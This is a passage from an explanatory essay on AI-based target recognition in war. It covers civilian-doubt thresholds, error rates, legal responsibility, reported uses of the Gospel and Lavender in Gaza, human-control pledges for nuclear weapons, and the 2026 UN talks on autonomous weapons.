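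The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It sets no numerical limit on doubt, but software needs one. Engineers who choose that limit are making a legal judgement, perhaps without noticing. If they set the threshold for classifying someone as a combatant at 0.9 and the scores are well calibrated, they accept up to a 10% chance that a person just above the threshold is a civilian.

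Low base rates make errors about people especially serious. Suppose software examines a million adults in a city, 20,000 of them fighters. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it marks 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so more than a third of its reports are wrong. These figures are invented. With real intelligence data, the labels would also be hard to check, because nobody has a reliable list of fighters.

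In *Known Unknowns* (2021), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel argued that autonomous military systems will encounter incomplete, poor or false data, and conditions that differ from those they were built for. Engineers can predict that some failures will happen, but not exactly when or how. The analysis is conceptual, but the radar tests on unfamiliar ground are a measured example of the same problem.

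The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, is particularly concerned about unpredictability. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, reports its argument that a bullet follows a predictable path, while an autonomous weapon may not behave predictably. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021, it has said that the restrictions should include limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of use.

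Limits on area and duration are sensible for learned software because they narrow the conditions that testers must cover, but they do not solve the problem of a civilian bus entering the permitted area. A ban on directly targeting people would avoid the hardest classification task, but states would still have to agree on what "directly" means, because people also sit inside tanks and lorries.

### Responsibility for a wrong target

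Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, so there might be no one to convict for such a violation. For example, a tested weapon could attack an ambulance because its network labelled the ambulance as an armoured carrier, even if the commander had followed every instruction and the engineers had met every requirement.

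Crootof proposed holding states liable for the harm, much as a company may have to pay for an accident even if no employee committed a crime. International law already makes states responsible for violations by their armed forces, but victims usually have no practical way to bring a claim. An investigator would also need records of the software version, the sensor data and the network's score.

Others can reply that the gap is smaller than it looks. A commander who uses a detector in snow after reading that it fails in snow may well be reckless. Good testing therefore affects responsibility as well as safety, because the results establish what the commander knew. The unpredictable failures that Holland Michel describes remain difficult, since knowing in general that software sometimes fails is a poor basis for convicting anyone of a particular mistake.

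### Could recognition software reduce civilian harm?

People also misidentify targets. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had followed an aid worker's car and believed he was loading explosives, but he was probably loading water containers. An Air Force review found that confirmation bias and poor communication were among the causes. It also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike.

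*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the research organisation CNA, proposed ways to prevent harm to civilians. For example, software could warn that someone has entered the area around a target or recognise a protective symbol such as a red cross. Machines can also be made to wait when a frightened soldier would shoot, and Marco Sassòli, a scholar of the laws of war, argued in 2014 that they might respect the law better in some respects because they feel no fear or anger.

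In Kabul, a warning about the child might have stopped the strike. Recognising the containers would not have been enough, because the team had misunderstood what the driver was doing. Software used only to warn against attacks is safer than software used to recommend them, because its false alarms usually cause only a delay or a missed opportunity. It can still do harm if it misses civilians and crews take the absence of a warning as proof that none are present.

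A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer deaths. The number of wrong attacks is

number of attacks × (1 − precision).

An army that makes 100 attacks a month with 85% precision hits 15 wrong targets. If software raises precision to 95% but also makes it possible to attack 300 targets a month, the army still hits 15 wrong ones. The argument that better recognition reduces mistaken attacks is therefore stronger when commanders use it to choose targets more carefully than when they use it to produce targets faster. Studies that measure only accuracy cannot show how commanders will use better recognition.

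### What is known about recent wars

The best-known example of machine-generated targets comes from Israel's operations in Gaza. In November 2023, Israel's armed forces announced that a system called the Gospel helped them produce targets quickly. Their former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said that analysts once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 in a day. Neither statement included an independent measurement of how many targets were correct.

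The allegations about a second system, Lavender, are much more serious. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a check of a sample had found 90% of the identifications correct, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person. If the same rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One source also alleged that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would make the 90% figure hard to interpret.

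The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No independent group has published an audit of it. By Abraham's account, Lavender differed from automatic target recognition because it classified people from surveillance records, such as their communications. Evidence about recognising tanks in images is therefore of little use in judging its accuracy.

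Fully autonomous attacks are harder to confirm. UN experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones capable of attacking without a data link, but their report did not prove that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot has often already selected the target, so the software tracks it without identifying it.

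The documented claim about the Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran is that it gave commanders information much faster, which does not show that the targets were correct. According to WFTV, activists alleged as of November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had operated in a few conflicts, but widespread use had not begun. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* mentions growing alarm about such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. That alarm does not prove that such a weapon carried out any particular attack, and investigators can seldom tell from wreckage whether a person or a program made the final choice.

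### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The difference in wording matters for early warning because, under the narrower statement, a president could make the final decision after a network had deleted or relabelled every track on the display. The 2022 promise also covers information, so it seems to require people to be involved in judging the warning, but it leaves open whether approving a filter's output is enough.

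In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution, which is not legally binding, called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to say so in their published policies. More than 110 states voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The United States had already promised not to let machines make nuclear decisions, so its vote shows only that it would not accept this resolution as the way to make that promise international.

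Verification is also difficult because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell from outside whether a warning centre uses a network or how much its officers rely on it. Boulanin and colleagues write that AI is harder to verify than launchers and warheads, and they recommend more openness and agreed limits on its nuclear uses. Participants in RAND's workshops thought that the sensor platforms might be easier to control than the software. Such controls could work for specialised satellites or drones, but many of the images now come from ordinary commercial satellites.

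### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had the task of agreeing on possible elements of a new instrument.

Support for negotiations based on the group's draft grew quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty, counted 42 states behind a joint statement in September 2025. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during the group's session in March 2026. The draft's content remained in dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints from earlier in 2026 that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability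 and reliability. Without traceable records, investigators would struggle to work out why a weapon had selected its target.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of delay. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

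The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. Reuters reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates argued through the final night over a few words.

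The parties to the conference agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the states moved from discussing possible elements to preparing an instrument but postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

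Even a binding protocol might leave out much of the software that finds targets, because the talks concern weapons that can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement. A satellite classifier that sends a list to an officer, or a filter that removes missile tracks from a warning display, would probably fall outside the rules, as many detectors do under Directive 3000.09.

Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating elsewhere if consensus fails. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, producing strong bans that the United States and Russia never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set clear limits for its members and influence other states, but it would not bind the countries developing the most capable systems unless they joined.
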